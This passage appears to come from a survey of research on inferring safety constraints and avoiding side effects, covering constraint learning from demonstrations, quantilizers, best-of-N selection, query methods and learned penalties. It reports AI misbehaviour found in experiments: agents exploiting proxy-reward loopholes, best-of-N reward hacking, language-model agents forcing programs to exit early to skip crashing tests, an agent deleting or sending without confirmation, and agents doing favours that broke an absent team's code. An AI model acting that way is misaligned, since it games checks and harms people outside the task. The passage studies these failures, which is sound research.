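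A detour can also reflect taste. If a member of the household enjoys the view from the long route, and the view is worth seven points to them, they will take that route whether or not there is a vase. Most methods assume that the stated reward includes everything the demonstrator wanted, so they infer a prohibition from any pleasure that the designer left out. Making the short route save more time would help to distinguish taste from a hard limit, because someone who likes the view will give it up if the saving is large enough, while someone under a hard limit will still take the detour.

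Habit can also be mistaken for a prohibition. In the eight-square room, if only B1 is off limits, there are two equally short ways round it, one down through C1 and the other along the top row. The maximum-entropy model gives each a probability of one half, so ten trips along the top row would have a probability of 1 in 1,024. The model therefore strongly favours a prohibition on C1 as well, though the person may just have taken the same route every day out of habit.

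Demonstrations provide no evidence about costs in places that no rewarding path crosses. Scobee and Sastry tested their method on a grid of 81 squares in which diagonal moves up and to the left were forbidden. The goal lay to the right, so demonstrators had no reason to make such moves, and the method never detected the prohibition. The omission is harmless for an agent with the same goal, but an agent whose goal lies up and to the left would break the rule.

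The inside of a forbidden region is hard to learn about for a similar reason. Chou and colleagues prove that demonstrations can establish only an outer shell of the region as unsafe, and that this shell is no thicker than the farthest the robot can move in one step. If the robot moves up to 10 centimetres per step and the region is a pond two metres wide, demonstrations can establish only the outermost 10 centimetres as unsafe. Any path to the middle has to land in the shell first, so a prohibition on the shell alone explains why nobody took it. A robot that could jump over the shell would have no evidence about the water beyond it.

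In other cases the inferred region is larger than the dangerous one. A careful driver avoids both hitting the wall and approaching it too fast to stop. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) argues that the inferred limit approximates this larger region, which contains all the states from which failure is unavoidable. The region's size depends on the vehicle. At 10 metres per second, a car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 metres to stop, and a car with brakes half as strong needs 20. A limit learned from drivers of the first car would therefore let the second car hit the wall.

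Finally, an imperfect expert can look like a constrained one, since a visitor who does not know about the short route also takes the long one. Chou and colleagues show how to allow for this if the designer can bound the demonstrator's inefficiency. If a demonstrated path may be up to 1 + δ times as long as the best permitted one, the designer can conclude only that alternatives shorter than the demonstrated length divided by 1 + δ break a limit. The long route past the vase takes ten steps and the short one takes four. The designer can therefore infer that the short route breaks a limit only if the household's route is less than two and a half times as long as the best permitted one. Otherwise, the designer can learn nothing about the vase from the trip.

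*Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (2020) uses demonstrations that no small change could improve, and notes that guarantees are difficult to obtain when even this condition fails. Demonstrators may also follow different limits, and a method that looks for one shared limit would miss the difference.

### Demonstrations of several tasks

An agent may be able to behave safely without identifying the true cost. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) describes constraint inference as a game. One player, the agent, looks for a policy that earns a high reward and incurs no more cost than the expert's. The other player chooses, from an agreed class of costs, the one on which the agent does worst relative to the expert. If the true cost belongs to that class, the second player can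 always choose it, so the agent cannot remain much worse than the expert on it.

They prove that after enough rounds, the game produces a cost with which an agent earns at least as much as the expert, and the agent's true cost exceeds the expert's by an amount that tends to zero. The expert must be safe but need not be optimal. The proof assumes that the designer knows the expert's average behaviour exactly, but a finite record can only approximate it.

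This guarantee covers a single task. A cost that forbids everything the expert did not do is adequate for that task, but it could make the next one impossible. Kim and colleagues therefore require one cost to fit the demonstrations of several tasks with different rewards. For example, a kitchen robot should avoid breaking plates both when it serves food and when it washes up, and people demonstrating both jobs visit much more of the kitchen than people demonstrating only one.

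Determining the whole cost this way would take many tasks. A cost has one unknown number for each combination of state and action, which makes 32 in the eight-square room with four possible moves. Each expert who uses the entire budget supplies one equation, because that expert's occupancy measure multiplied by the cost must equal the budget. Kim and colleagues therefore require as many optimal experts as there are combinations, with none a mixture of the others. Scobee and Sastry's grid, with 81 squares and eight moves, would need 648. But no number of experts can separate costs that every policy incurs together, such as the costs of stepping onto and off the vase's square.

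Kim and colleagues regard full identification as an unnecessarily ambitious goal, since the agent needs to be right only about the places its tasks take it. If old and new tasks come at random from the same distribution, the number of tasks needed grows in proportion to

log(|F|/δ) × T²/ε²

where F is the set of candidate costs, δ is the accepted chance of failure, T is the length of a task and ε is the accepted error. Halving the error takes four times as many tasks, but squaring the number of candidates at most doubles it. With enough tasks, the learned cost leads to policies that, averaged over new tasks, are nearly as safe and earn nearly as much as the experts. An unusual task could still go badly wrong.

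### Mixtures of safe behaviour

All of this requires the designer to know what each demonstrator was trying to do. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023) drop that requirement in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*. Suppose one member of the household always takes the long route, and another squeezes past the vase on 20% of trips. Nobody knows what either wanted, but both stayed within the budget. If a robot randomly picks one of them to copy before each trip, its expected cost is a weighted average of theirs, so it also stays within the budget.

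The robot can therefore safely squeeze past the vase on up to 20% of trips, with the exact share depending on its own reward. More generally, a policy is safe if its average *features*, measured quantities such as speed or distance from the next car, match those of some mixture of the demonstrators. This guarantee requires the unknown cost to be a weighted sum of the features. The set of mixtures has flat sides, so a computer can write it as a list of ordinary cost limits and solve the resulting constrained MDP for any new reward.

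The demonstrators can be arbitrarily inefficient, as long as they are safe. Lindner and colleagues also prove that no set larger than the set of mixtures is guaranteed to be safe. For any policy outside it, there are some rewards and costs under which all the demonstrations are optimal but that policy is unsafe.

Kim and colleagues object that an agent confined to mixtures may do very badly at a task nobody demonstrated, because it can only recombine what people have done. Their agent can try something new, but only because they assume that the rewards are known and that their class of costs contains the true one. If the class leaves out the true cost, their guarantee fails. Which method is better depends on whether the designer can defend those two assumptions.

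Lindner and colleagues calculated how many demonstrators would make the set of mixtures large enough for the robot to lose no reward on a new task. The true safe set has a limited number of corners, and for any reward that is linear in the features, at least one corner is a best policy, so the demonstrators have to reveal the relevant corners. With ten features and four limits, there are on the order of 1,000 corners, and the theorem guarantees a 95% chance of losing nothing with about 200,000 perfectly optimal demonstrators. If demonstrators only tend to prefer better policies, the theorem still guarantees eventual success, but with β = 1 and γ = 0.9 the number of demonstrators exceeds 10⁴⁴. These numbers are sufficient, and far fewer demonstrators may be enough in practice, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

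Estimating each demonstrator's average behaviour also takes data. With 100 demonstrators, the same ten features and four limits, and γ = 0.9, about 45,000 recorded trips from each would keep the excess cost below 0.1 with 95% confidence. The highest possible cost on this scale is 10.

### Learning a penalty instead

*Inverse reinforcement learning*, an older and larger field, infers a reward from demonstrations without any separate limit. Lindner and colleagues give two reasons against using it here, both illustrated by the room with the vase. The household takes the short route on a quarter of its trips. An inferred reward can explain this mixture only if it scores the two routes equally, and an agent trained on that reward may break the vase every time.

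Their other reason is that a single penalty may not explain the household's behaviour across several tasks. If the short route saves six points in one task, the routes tie when the penalty for breaking the vase is exactly 6. If the short route is worth 12 extra points in a second task, the penalty has to be exactly 12, so no single penalty fits both. Kim and colleagues reply that their method avoids this problem because it scales the shared cost separately for each task. If that cost is 10, λ is 0.6 for the first task and 1.2 for the second.

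Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, nevertheless found that ordinary reward inference can also be used to infer a cost. Kim and colleagues' game has three nested searches, for the cost c, for λ and for the policy. If the class of candidate costs includes every non-negative multiple of each of its members, choosing c and then λ is equivalent to choosing their product, so the search for λ is unnecessary. The designer can keep the known reward r and infer only the penalty to subtract from it.

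In the vase example, this gives a penalty of 6, where the longer method might give a cost of 10 and λ = 0.6. For a new task, the agent should treat the learned penalty as a cost and find a new multiplier. With a cost of 6, the equivalent budget is 1.5, and the second task needs λ = 2. This answers Lindner and colleagues' objection about several tasks, as long as the agent keeps both the budget and the penalty.

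The simplification has a theoretical drawback. A network whose output lies between 0 and 1, like the one Anwar and colleagues used, cannot represent every multiple of a cost. A class of functions that can represent every multiple has no upper limit, but Kim and colleagues' proof requires an upper limit. Hugessen and colleagues respond that the proof seldom applies to large neural networks. In simulations, their simpler method performed at least as well as an established one.

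In *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that inferring a correction to the reward takes fewer samples than inferring a cost. However, the correction may fail to keep an agent safe in a new environment, and they found that transferring a cost reduces this problem. Suppose the short route through a room breaks the vase but saves 6 points, so that a penalty of 6 makes it tie with the long route. In a larger room where the short route saves 10 points, an agent with the same penalty would always break the vase, whereas an agent with a cost and a budget would look for a new λ.

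Many costs fit the same behaviour, so a theory of how much data is needed cannot take the one true cost as its target. Yue, Li and Liu (2025), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, instead estimate the *feasible cost set*, which contains every cost consistent with the expert. They analyse how errors in estimating the environment and the expert's policy affect the estimate of this set, and give two efficient exploration strategies. The first reduces a bound on the error in the estimated costs, and the second keeps exploration close to policies that are plausibly optimal. They also bound the number of samples each strategy needs.

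More exploration brings the estimated set of costs closer to the true feasible set, but the agent still has to decide how to act when the costs in the estimated set differ. It could stay within budget under all of them. If the demonstrators' rewards are also unknown, Lindner and colleagues' theorem implies that such an agent can only mix the demonstrated behaviours.

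## Experiments with demonstrations

Researchers have tested both uses of demonstrations, almost always in simulators. Some agents only stay near the demonstrated behaviour, as quantilizers do, while others infer a forbidden region and plan around it.

### Quantilizers on three tasks

In 2019, Carey tested quantilizers on three modified games, each with a proxy reward that differed from the true one:

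- In Mountain Car, a car sits between two hills, and its true score falls by one at every step until it reaches a finish line on the right. The proxy reward is how far to the right the car is at each step. Carey recorded 901 demonstrations by playing the game.
- In Hopper, a one-legged robot earns its true score by staying up and moving forward. The proxy reward is how far its ankle leans forward on average. Carey and a student volunteer recorded 3,835 demonstrations in about four hours.
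- In Video Pinball, the proxy reward is the game's own score. The true score subtracts a penalty for the time the ball spends between two bumpers, where a player can trap it and collect points by nudging the table. The 380 demonstrations came from a public collection of human play.

Agents trained to maximise the proxy found the loophole every time. The car stayed on the right-hand hill without going to the finish line, the robot leaned forward until it fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball. All three earned a high proxy reward but a low true reward.

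To build a quantilizer, Carey ranked whole demonstrations by proxy reward, kept the top fraction q and trained a neural network to imitate them. The quantilizers earned more true reward than the maximiser in all three tasks. Compared with a network that imitated every demonstration, however, they were clearly better only in Hopper with q = 0.01, and somewhat worse in Mountain Car and Video Pinball. The claim in the study's abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines is therefore too generous.

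In theory, quantilization should have worked best in Video Pinball, the only one of the three tasks where a quantilizer has a guarantee. The success in Hopper can be explained more simply, because leaning further forward went with better hopping in the human demonstrations, which made the top 1% better examples to copy. In Video Pinball, even the proxy reward showed no clear trend as q fell. The networks were evidently not reproducing the higher-scoring play they had trained on, so the result is weak evidence about the theorem.

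A shortage of data may have contributed. The top 1% amounts to about 38 demonstrations in Hopper, nine in Mountain Car and four in Video Pinball. The Hopper agent also departed from the theory in a way unrelated to q. Demonstrators controlled each joint with keys that allowed only full force in either direction or no force. The agent applied the average of the forces its network predicted, so it could use intermediate forces that no demonstrator had used, which Taylor's constraint forbids.

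### Choosing among many answers

Best-of-N selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of N candidates, is subject to the same cap as a quantilizer with q = 1/N. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) measured the effect of increasing N to 512. A reward model chose among a small language model's answers to questions, and the true reward was whether the chosen answer was correct. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose to 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% at N = 512. With more candidates to choose from, the reward model increasingly gave its highest score to unusual answers that were wrong.

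The remedy is *pessimism*, which means lowering the score of any answer that the reward model is likely to misjudge. The new score for an answer y to a question x is

r(x, y) − λ ‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖²

Here r is the reward model's score, and T is a list of numbers from inside the reward model that represents the question and answer. P is a second network that predicts T. Yu and colleagues trained P on the language model's ordinary answers, so its squared error is larger for less familiar answers. This error is the penalty, and λ sets its weight. The method still chooses among N draws, so Taylor's bound still applies.

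The table gives the highest accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512:

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | BigBench-Hard (other reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |
| Both | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

Yu and colleagues trained P only on GSM8K questions. On the two unfamiliar sets, the reward model was so unreliable that giving it any weight made the results worse, so the best rule was to pick the most familiar answer.

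Familiarity is only a crude guide to whether an answer is good, though. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer about laundry first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. In another, a short, correct answer about hamsters and guinea pigs rose from 976th to first. Only the second answer followed the required format, so the penalty may have reflected format as much as correctness. The penalty would also fail to discourage a harm that is common in ordinary answers, because that harm would be familiar. P can also predict T too well. Larger versions of P were more accurate, even for strange answers, and the final accuracy on GSM8K was slightly lower.

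In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted how often a simulated robot arm touched an obstacle or a person's hand, or gripped an object in a forbidden way. These violations resemble side effects. The robot's policy proposed N short sequences of movements, and a verifier simulated each one and scored it for progress and safety. With a perfect verifier, raising N from 1 to 75 reduced the share of episodes with a violation from 10.3% to 4.5%. With three deliberately faulty verifiers, the share fell only to 9.1% on average.

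In some tasks, harm increased with the number of candidates, N. With one faulty verifier, violations while placing a banana rose from 40% of episodes at N = 5 to 80% at N = 50. Khattar and colleagues selected this task because it showed the effect, and each figure comes from ten episodes. When they discarded every candidate that the verifier predicted would be unsafe, the number of unsafe choices on the same set of decisions still rose from 95 at N = 5 to 161 at N = 75. A wider search finds more high-scoring movements whose danger the verifier fails to predict, and no filter that relies on the verifier can remove them.

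Taylor's bound offers no protection here, because ten times a violation rate of 10.3% is more than 100%, and the robot makes a new selection up to 40 times in an episode. Choosing candidates at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely, helped a little. At N = 75 it reduced violations from 7.8% to 5.2% with one faulty verifier and from 9.5% to 7.2% with another, but the best degree of randomness depended on the fault. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the point where further selection starts to reduce the true reward the *hacking threshold*. In a toy problem with a known true reward, a softened best-of-N could stop exactly at this threshold, but a designer who does not know the true reward has to guess where it is.

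Reward hacking was rare in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026), where an AI judge found it in only 17 of 2,300 successful attempts by language-model agents at computer tasks, with no significant increase under best-of-N. In three of the 17, the agent made a program exit early to skip the part that crashed. The judge looked for cheating on the tests, so the count does not measure how often the agents damaged something the tests did not check.

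### Inferring limits from safe paths

An agent that infers the limit could, in principle, move further from the demonstrations. Many methods need examples of unsafe behaviour to do this, either from an agent that breaks limits while it practises or from recordings that may include violations. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, from October 2026, describes a method called CF-KKT that learns the limit from safe demonstrations alone. It replaces the unsafe examples with hypothetical ones:

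1. Train a network on the demonstrations to predict the next state from the current state and action.
2. Start from a point on a demonstrated path and alter the next 24 actions at random, in 64 different ways. Use the network to predict where each version would lead and how much reward it would earn, including an estimate of the reward after the 24 steps.
3. Keep the altered paths that would have earned more than the expert's, and train a second network, the constraint, to mark them as forbidden.
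4. Train the constraint to permit everything the expert did, and to place its boundary where the expert could not have gained by a small change without crossing it.

The third step applies the argument from untaken paths. The fourth uses the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, a standard test of whether a solution is the best one under a constraint. Under these conditions, a limit affects a path only if the path touches it, and where they touch, the limit balances the gain from moving further.

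The reasoning in the third step assumes a perfect expert and a perfect model, but it worked well in practice. On five simulated robots, 92% to 100% of the hypothetical paths that the method kept broke the true limit. Looking 24 steps ahead was important for some robots. For HalfCheetah, a running robot with a limit on its position, none of the altered paths broke the limit at the first step, but 83% were breaking it by the last.

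The clearest test of the learned boundary used four two-dimensional mazes with a hidden forbidden region. Each method was scored on overlap, which is the area that both the learned map and the true map mark as forbidden, divided by the area that either marks. CF-KKT averaged 0.707, compared with 0.425 for ICSDICE, its main rival, which also learned from recordings that could include violations. So that the scores were comparable, each method marked as forbidden the 15% of points it rated most dangerous. The comparison therefore tests how well each method ranks the points, but not how large a region it would forbid without that fixed percentage.

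A planner then used the maps to find routes. With CF-KKT's maps, it spent 4.2% to 9.3% of its time in the forbidden region, depending on the maze, compared with 14.0% to 20.9% with ICSDICE's maps. Even with the true map, the figure reached 6.0% in one maze because the controller cut corners.

The robot tasks had more complicated movements but simple limits. The table gives the average number of steps out of 1,000 on which the trained robot broke the limit:

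| Robot | Hidden limit | ICSDICE | CF-KKT | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Forward speed | 87.5 | 2.8 | 97% |
| BlockedAnt | Combined speed of four joints | 82.3 | 15.3 | 81% |
| BlockedHopper | Angle of the foot | 110.6 | 17.6 | 84% |
| HalfCheetah | Position | 83.0 | 54.3 | 35% |
| Walker | Forward speed | 170.1 | 74.3 | 56% |

CF-KKT also earned more reward than ICSDICE on BlockedAnt and BlockedHopper, but on the other robots the extra safety reduced its reward somewhat. On Walker, a third method had only 37.6 violations but earned much less reward. The claim to need no unsafe data applies to learning the constraint, not to training the robot's final policy. To train that policy, the researchers used another 200,000 recorded steps of imperfect behaviour and removed those that the learned constraint marked as forbidden.

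The method needs both sources of information. A constraint trained only on the hypothetical paths rejected every step in a set of test recordings. HalfCheetah then had no violations, but only because it achieved nothing. Its reward was −3, compared with 2,338 under the full method. A constraint trained only on the KKT conditions was too permissive on four of the five robots. For Ant, it accepted 99% of the test steps, of which 77% were actually permitted, while the full method accepted 68%.

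In a separate test, the researchers specified the form of the limit in advance, so a variant of the method had only a single number to estimate from one demonstration. HalfCheetah and BlockedAnt both had to keep their position above −3. The estimates were −2.98 for HalfCheetah and −2.05 for BlockedAnt. The BlockedAnt estimate was too cautious, since it ruled out some safe positions. ICSDICE's estimate for BlockedAnt, −3.99, was wrong by a similar amount but would let the robot go well past the limit. The researchers link the error in their −2.05 estimate to the BlockedAnt demonstration, which fitted the KKT conditions less well than the others.

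CF-KKT also relies on knowing the reward formula. Replacing the true formula with a network trained to predict the reward raised violations on BlockedAnt from 15.3 to 89.4. Training the network to match the reward's slope as well as its value reduced them to 67.0, but someone who has only observed rewards would not know the slope.

Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, measured more directly how much safety is lost by inferring a limit. They used a learned constraint to label simulated states as safe or unsafe, then trained a *safety filter* on those labels. A safety filter changes a controller's actions only when they would lead out of the safe region, and then as little as possible. For comparison, they trained a second filter on the true labels. A simulated car collided on 1.8% of runs with the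 inferred labels and 0.3% with the true ones. For a simulated quadrotor drone, the rates were 17.1% and 1.5%. A slower version of the training reduced the drone's collision rate from 17.1% to 9.3%. With two other methods that also learned from demonstrations, the drone crashed on more than 65% of runs.

### Forty demonstrations at a keyboard

The experts in these constraint experiments were computer programs. In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) instead recorded people steering simulated robots from a keyboard, collecting 40 demonstrations for each of four tasks. None of the demonstrations broke a limit.

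The SafeQIL method adjusts the agent's *Q-values*, which predict the total future reward from taking a given action in a given state, instead of estimating a cost function. A separate network estimates the probability that a state comes from the demonstrations. The agent earns the ordinary reward in familiar states, but in unfamiliar ones it receives the logarithm of that probability, which is about −0.7 at 50% and −4.6 at 1%. The method also discourages the agent from giving an action in an unfamiliar state a higher Q-value than it gives to a comparable step in the demonstrations, because the agent might otherwise enter unfamiliar states expecting a large reward. The agent can still pass through an unfamiliar state, but it has a reason to return to familiar ones.

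The table shows average reward and then average cost per episode:

| Task | Agent with no limit | SafeQIL | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal among hazards | 27.5, 49 | 5.3, 34 | 11.4, 0 |
| Circle within boundaries | 58.8, 392 | 27.1, 29 | 24.3, 0 |
| Press buttons | 19.5, 299 | −3.8, 70 | 14.1, 0 |
| Push an object | 1.5, 245 | −0.6, 57 | 7.5, 0 |

SafeQIL reduced the cost by 30% to 92%. But in three of the four tasks, the agent got less reward and had a higher cost than the people it learned from. In the button task, its average reward was negative, and the standard deviation of its cost across three training runs (73) was larger than the average cost.

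Rival methods also had trouble. In the goal task, the constraint method of Anwar and colleagues had a cost of 62.6 under one group of settings, while the same agent with no constraint had a cost of 61.0. A later variant that estimates a range of possible constraints did better than SafeQIL in the circling task, with a cost of 5.5 and almost the same reward. In the button task it halved SafeQIL's cost, but its reward fell to −14.1. These results are much less encouraging than those for CF-KKT. The tasks and methods differ, so the human demonstrations may not be the reason, but theorems about perfect experts do not apply to demonstrations that people give with a keyboard.

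### Asking for an informative demonstration

A learner may learn more from a few demonstrations if it can choose them. In the eight-square room, one trip showed that B1 or C1 was off limits, but not which one. A learner that could request demonstrations would ask for a trip starting from C1.

*Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025) turns this idea into an algorithm for continuous spaces. It represents the limit with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a best estimate and its uncertainty at every point. The algorithm draws several plausible boundaries from the model and finds the point on each where the uncertainty is highest. It then requests a demonstration whose start and goal lie on either side of that point, so that the shortest permitted path probably has to touch the boundary there. Touching the boundary reveals its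 position and direction, which is more informative than a path through open space that shows only that the space is permitted.

Qiu and colleagues compared these requests with random ones. For three forbidden shapes and a simulated wheeled vehicle, the algorithm classified between 99.6% and 100% of test points correctly, compared with 94.9% to 99.1% with random requests. On the hardest shape, it misclassified 11 of 2,500 points, compared with 127 with random requests, most of them near the boundary. For a simulated quadcopter, its accuracy was 99.2%, compared with 94.2% with random requests. The algorithm also did better with a physical robot arm and a real obstacle, though that comparison was visual, with no accuracy figure.

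Requesting demonstrations near a boundary carries some risk. The algorithm accepted start and goal points that had only a 55% probability of being safe under its model, and in some cases only 30%. An optimisation program computed the demonstrations in these experiments, so an unsafe request harmed no one. A person could refuse to start from a dangerous place, and the refusal would provide information, but only if they recognised the danger.

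### A room as the trace of a demonstration

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah et al., 2019) considers a robot that has no recorded demonstrations but is in a room where people have been living. The paper treats the room's current state as the result of behaviour the robot did not see. If a fragile vase is still standing in the middle of a busy room, people have probably been walking around it.

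Suppose people who did not care about the vase would knock it over on one crossing in 20. The chance that it would survive 100 crossings is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so a vase that is intact after 100 crossings is strong evidence that somebody has been careful. If people have crossed the room only five times since the vase arrived, it had a 77% chance of surviving even if nobody cared. The strength of the evidence depends on how long people have been acting and how easily they could have changed things. The room provides almost no evidence about whether people mind walking on the carpet, because the room would look the same either way.

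The algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, assumes, like the maximum-entropy model, that people usually choose better actions. It considers the histories that could have led to the present state and searches for a reward that makes this state likely. Shah and colleagues used it in small test environments to avoid side effects and to learn tasks that people would want the robot to carry out. They argue that people have already arranged the world to suit themselves, so a careless change is more likely than inaction to make it worse. This is a reason to compare an agent's effects with those of doing nothing, as Taylor's definition of cost does.

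Considering every possible history is practical only in a small grid. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to simulated robots by using neural networks to infer the actions that probably preceded a state. From a single state of an expert robot in motion, the agent could reproduce a particular skill. This shows how much information a single state can contain, but copying a skill is a different problem from inferring that a vase should be left intact. The approach also works only for harms that leave a trace, so it would miss noise at night, which leaves the room unchanged.

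### Simulated experts and simple limits

The simulated experts make constraint inference look easier than it would be in a home. The maze demonstrations for CF-KKT came from a path-planning program that was given the forbidden region, and Yang and Sibai's came from controllers that were given the true limit. Such experts come close to meeting the methods' assumption that the demonstrator earns as much reward as the limit allows. People take detours out of habit or because they like the view, but these demonstrations include no such detours.

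The hidden limits were also simple. Most were a maximum speed or angle, a minimum position, or a region with a regular shape, and any designer who had thought of them could have written each one in a line. More importantly, the robot's inputs always included the quantity that the limit depended on. The maze learner did not know that the limit depended only on position, but it did receive position as an input. No hidden limit depended on something the robot could not perceive, like the rug missing from the robot's model in Saisubramanian and Zilberstein's simulation.

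Because the researchers knew the true limit, they could also use it to adjust their methods. Papadopoulos and Vouros tuned SafeQIL and its rivals for each task to improve the balance between reward and true cost. Yang and Sibai's filter is highly sensitive to its threshold between safe and unsafe, and they recommend testing several values and keeping the one that performs best on validation data, which requires someone to recognise the collisions. A designer who could not recognise the harm would have to choose these settings without that information, and the published figures do not show how well the methods would then perform.

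Violation counts also ignore severity. In the robot tasks for CF-KKT, a step just over the speed limit counts the same as a step at twice the limit. A method could therefore halve its violations but cause more damage, if the remaining violations were severe enough.

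## Experiments with questions, ratings and warnings

A recording of a person taking a detour does not show whether they were protecting a vase or enjoying the view, but people can also answer questions, rate behaviour or warn the agent when something goes wrong. Most experiments with this kind of evidence still use a program in place of the person.

### Asking what may change

*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) describes an agent that asks the user which features of its surroundings it may change. The agent sorts these features into three groups. It may change *free* features, such as its own location, and must leave *locked* ones alone. The rest are *unknown*, and the agent treats them as locked until the user gives permission. In a constrained MDP, this amounts to a positive cost for changing any locked or unknown feature and a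 budget of zero.

Asking about every unknown feature would be tedious for the user, so the agent first discards those that cannot matter. In the main example, a robot has to reach a switch quickly. The fastest route crosses a carpet. The alternatives all require opening a door, and some also require moving one of two boxes. A third box and another door are not on any route the robot would choose, whatever the user permitted. To find the relevant features, the algorithm plans with nothing locked, locks features that the plan would change, plans again, and repeats this until no new features turn up. In the example, it had to plan for only five of the 16 combinations of the four relevant features.

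The agent may then ask one question about a fixed number of features. It chooses the question with the smallest *maximum regret*, which is the most it could lose by not asking a different question. Suppose a robot has a permitted route worth 40 points and may ask about two features. It would earn 49 by crossing the rug, 50 by crossing the rug and moving a chair, and 47 by brushing past a plant.

| Features in the question | Least favourable case | Maximum regret |
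|---|---|---|
| Rug and chair | The robot may touch only the plant | 47 − 40 = 7 |
| Rug and plant | The robot may change the rug and the chair | 50 − 49 = 1 |
| Chair and plant | The robot may change the rug and the chair | 50 − 40 = 10 |

The robot should ask about the rug and the plant, even though the best route involves the chair. A greedy method that starts from that route would ask about the rug and the chair.

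Zhang and colleagues tested the algorithm on 1,500 random layouts of a 6-by-6 grid with ten carpets. It found the same questions as an exhaustive search, in less time. Its advantage over greedy and random questions was largest when there were many relevant features and the robot could ask about only a few. A program calculated the regret of each question and no users took part, so the test provides no evidence about whether people can answer such questions reliably. A badly chosen question is harmless because the robot acts only on explicit permission, but the robot cannot ask about a carpet that is missing from its model.

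The 2018 method assumes that the robot already knows one safe route. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, a 2020 follow-up by the same researchers, drops this assumption. Its agent tries to ask as few questions as possible before it either finds a safe policy or proves that none exists.

Language-model agents can also learn to ask before they act. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, built a simulated office in which every tool has a label for its effect, such as "read" or "destructive". Before a destructive step, such as deleting an event or sending an email, the agent must propose it and wait for the user to confirm. A script plays the user, and a program checks the record. One small model deleted or sent something without confirmation 94 times in one set of tests. Training on good examples raised its task success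 from 53% to 99% on familiar kinds of task, but the habit of asking carried over only partly to unfamiliar tools. The designers decided in advance which tools were destructive, so the agent learned when to ask but not what a particular user would mind.

### Penalties learned from approval and correction

Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020), in *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects*, proposed an agent that learns a penalty for side effects after deployment. They gave a fuller account in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (2022). Their method reverses the constrained MDP by capping the loss of reward and minimising the penalty:

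minimise E[penalty]

subject to E[task reward] ≥ best possible task reward − δ

The allowed loss δ is called the *slack*. In the room with the vase, the robot needs a slack of 6 to go around the vase every time. A program can find the smallest sufficient slack by planning once with all actions allowed and once with every harmful action removed, then subtracting the second plan's value from the first's. If removing the harmful actions leaves no plan, the side effect is unavoidable and the user has to choose the slack.

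The agent can learn the penalty from several kinds of feedback:

- **Exact penalties.** A person gives the correct penalty for randomly chosen actions, which is an ideal that few people could meet.
- **Approval.** A person accepts or rejects randomly chosen actions. A strict judge rejects every side effect, and a lenient one rejects only severe side effects.
- **Correction.** A person watches the agent work, interrupts a harmful action and names a better one.
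- **Demonstration.** The agent compares its own plan with a person's and assumes that any difference marks a side effect.
- **Exploration.** The agent tries random actions in a simulator that reports the penalties.

A statistical model then extends the penalties to situations that the feedback didn't cover.

Saisubramanian and colleagues tested all of these on a robot that dirties a rug by pushing a box over it and on a car that splashes water from puddles. A mild side effect had a penalty of 5 and a severe one 10, and a program supplied the feedback. Correction needed the fewest samples. Strict approval also reduced the damage considerably after 500 queries, but with lenient approval the agent still caused mild damage. When every route did some damage, strict approval worked less well because the feedback did not show whether a penalty was 5 or 10. Learning from demonstrations was less reliable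 because the agent got no information about places the demonstrator never went.

All the methods depended on what the agent could perceive. When the researchers removed the floor type from the robot's inputs, the feedback became contradictory, because pushing the box was harmful on one square and harmless on another that the robot could not distinguish from it.

The task also takes priority over avoiding the side effect. With a slack of only 3, a robot that must pick one route will break the vase on every trip. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) therefore describes the method as unsuitable for safety-critical harm. It suits problems like splashes and dirty rugs, where users may reasonably accept some damage to complete the task.

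### Penalising harmful favours

Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues (2024), in *Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, extended learned penalties and slack to teams of agents, whose actions may do harm only in combination. In October 2026, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein studied cooperation between language models with an explicit penalty in *The Helpful Agent Problem*. Two agents worked on separate tasks in a shared codebase, and one sometimes needed a favour from the other, a change to a file that only the other could edit. The obvious version of the change broke software belonging to an absent team, but a safe version was always available.

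With no penalty, 43.9% of the favours harmed the absent team. Penalising harmful favours reduced this share to 24.1%. Each condition had 20 runs of ten tasks, so the percentages correspond to these counts:

| | No penalty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 200 | 200 |
| Favours | 155 | 141 |
| Harmful favours | 68 | 34 |
| Harmless favours | 87 | 107 |

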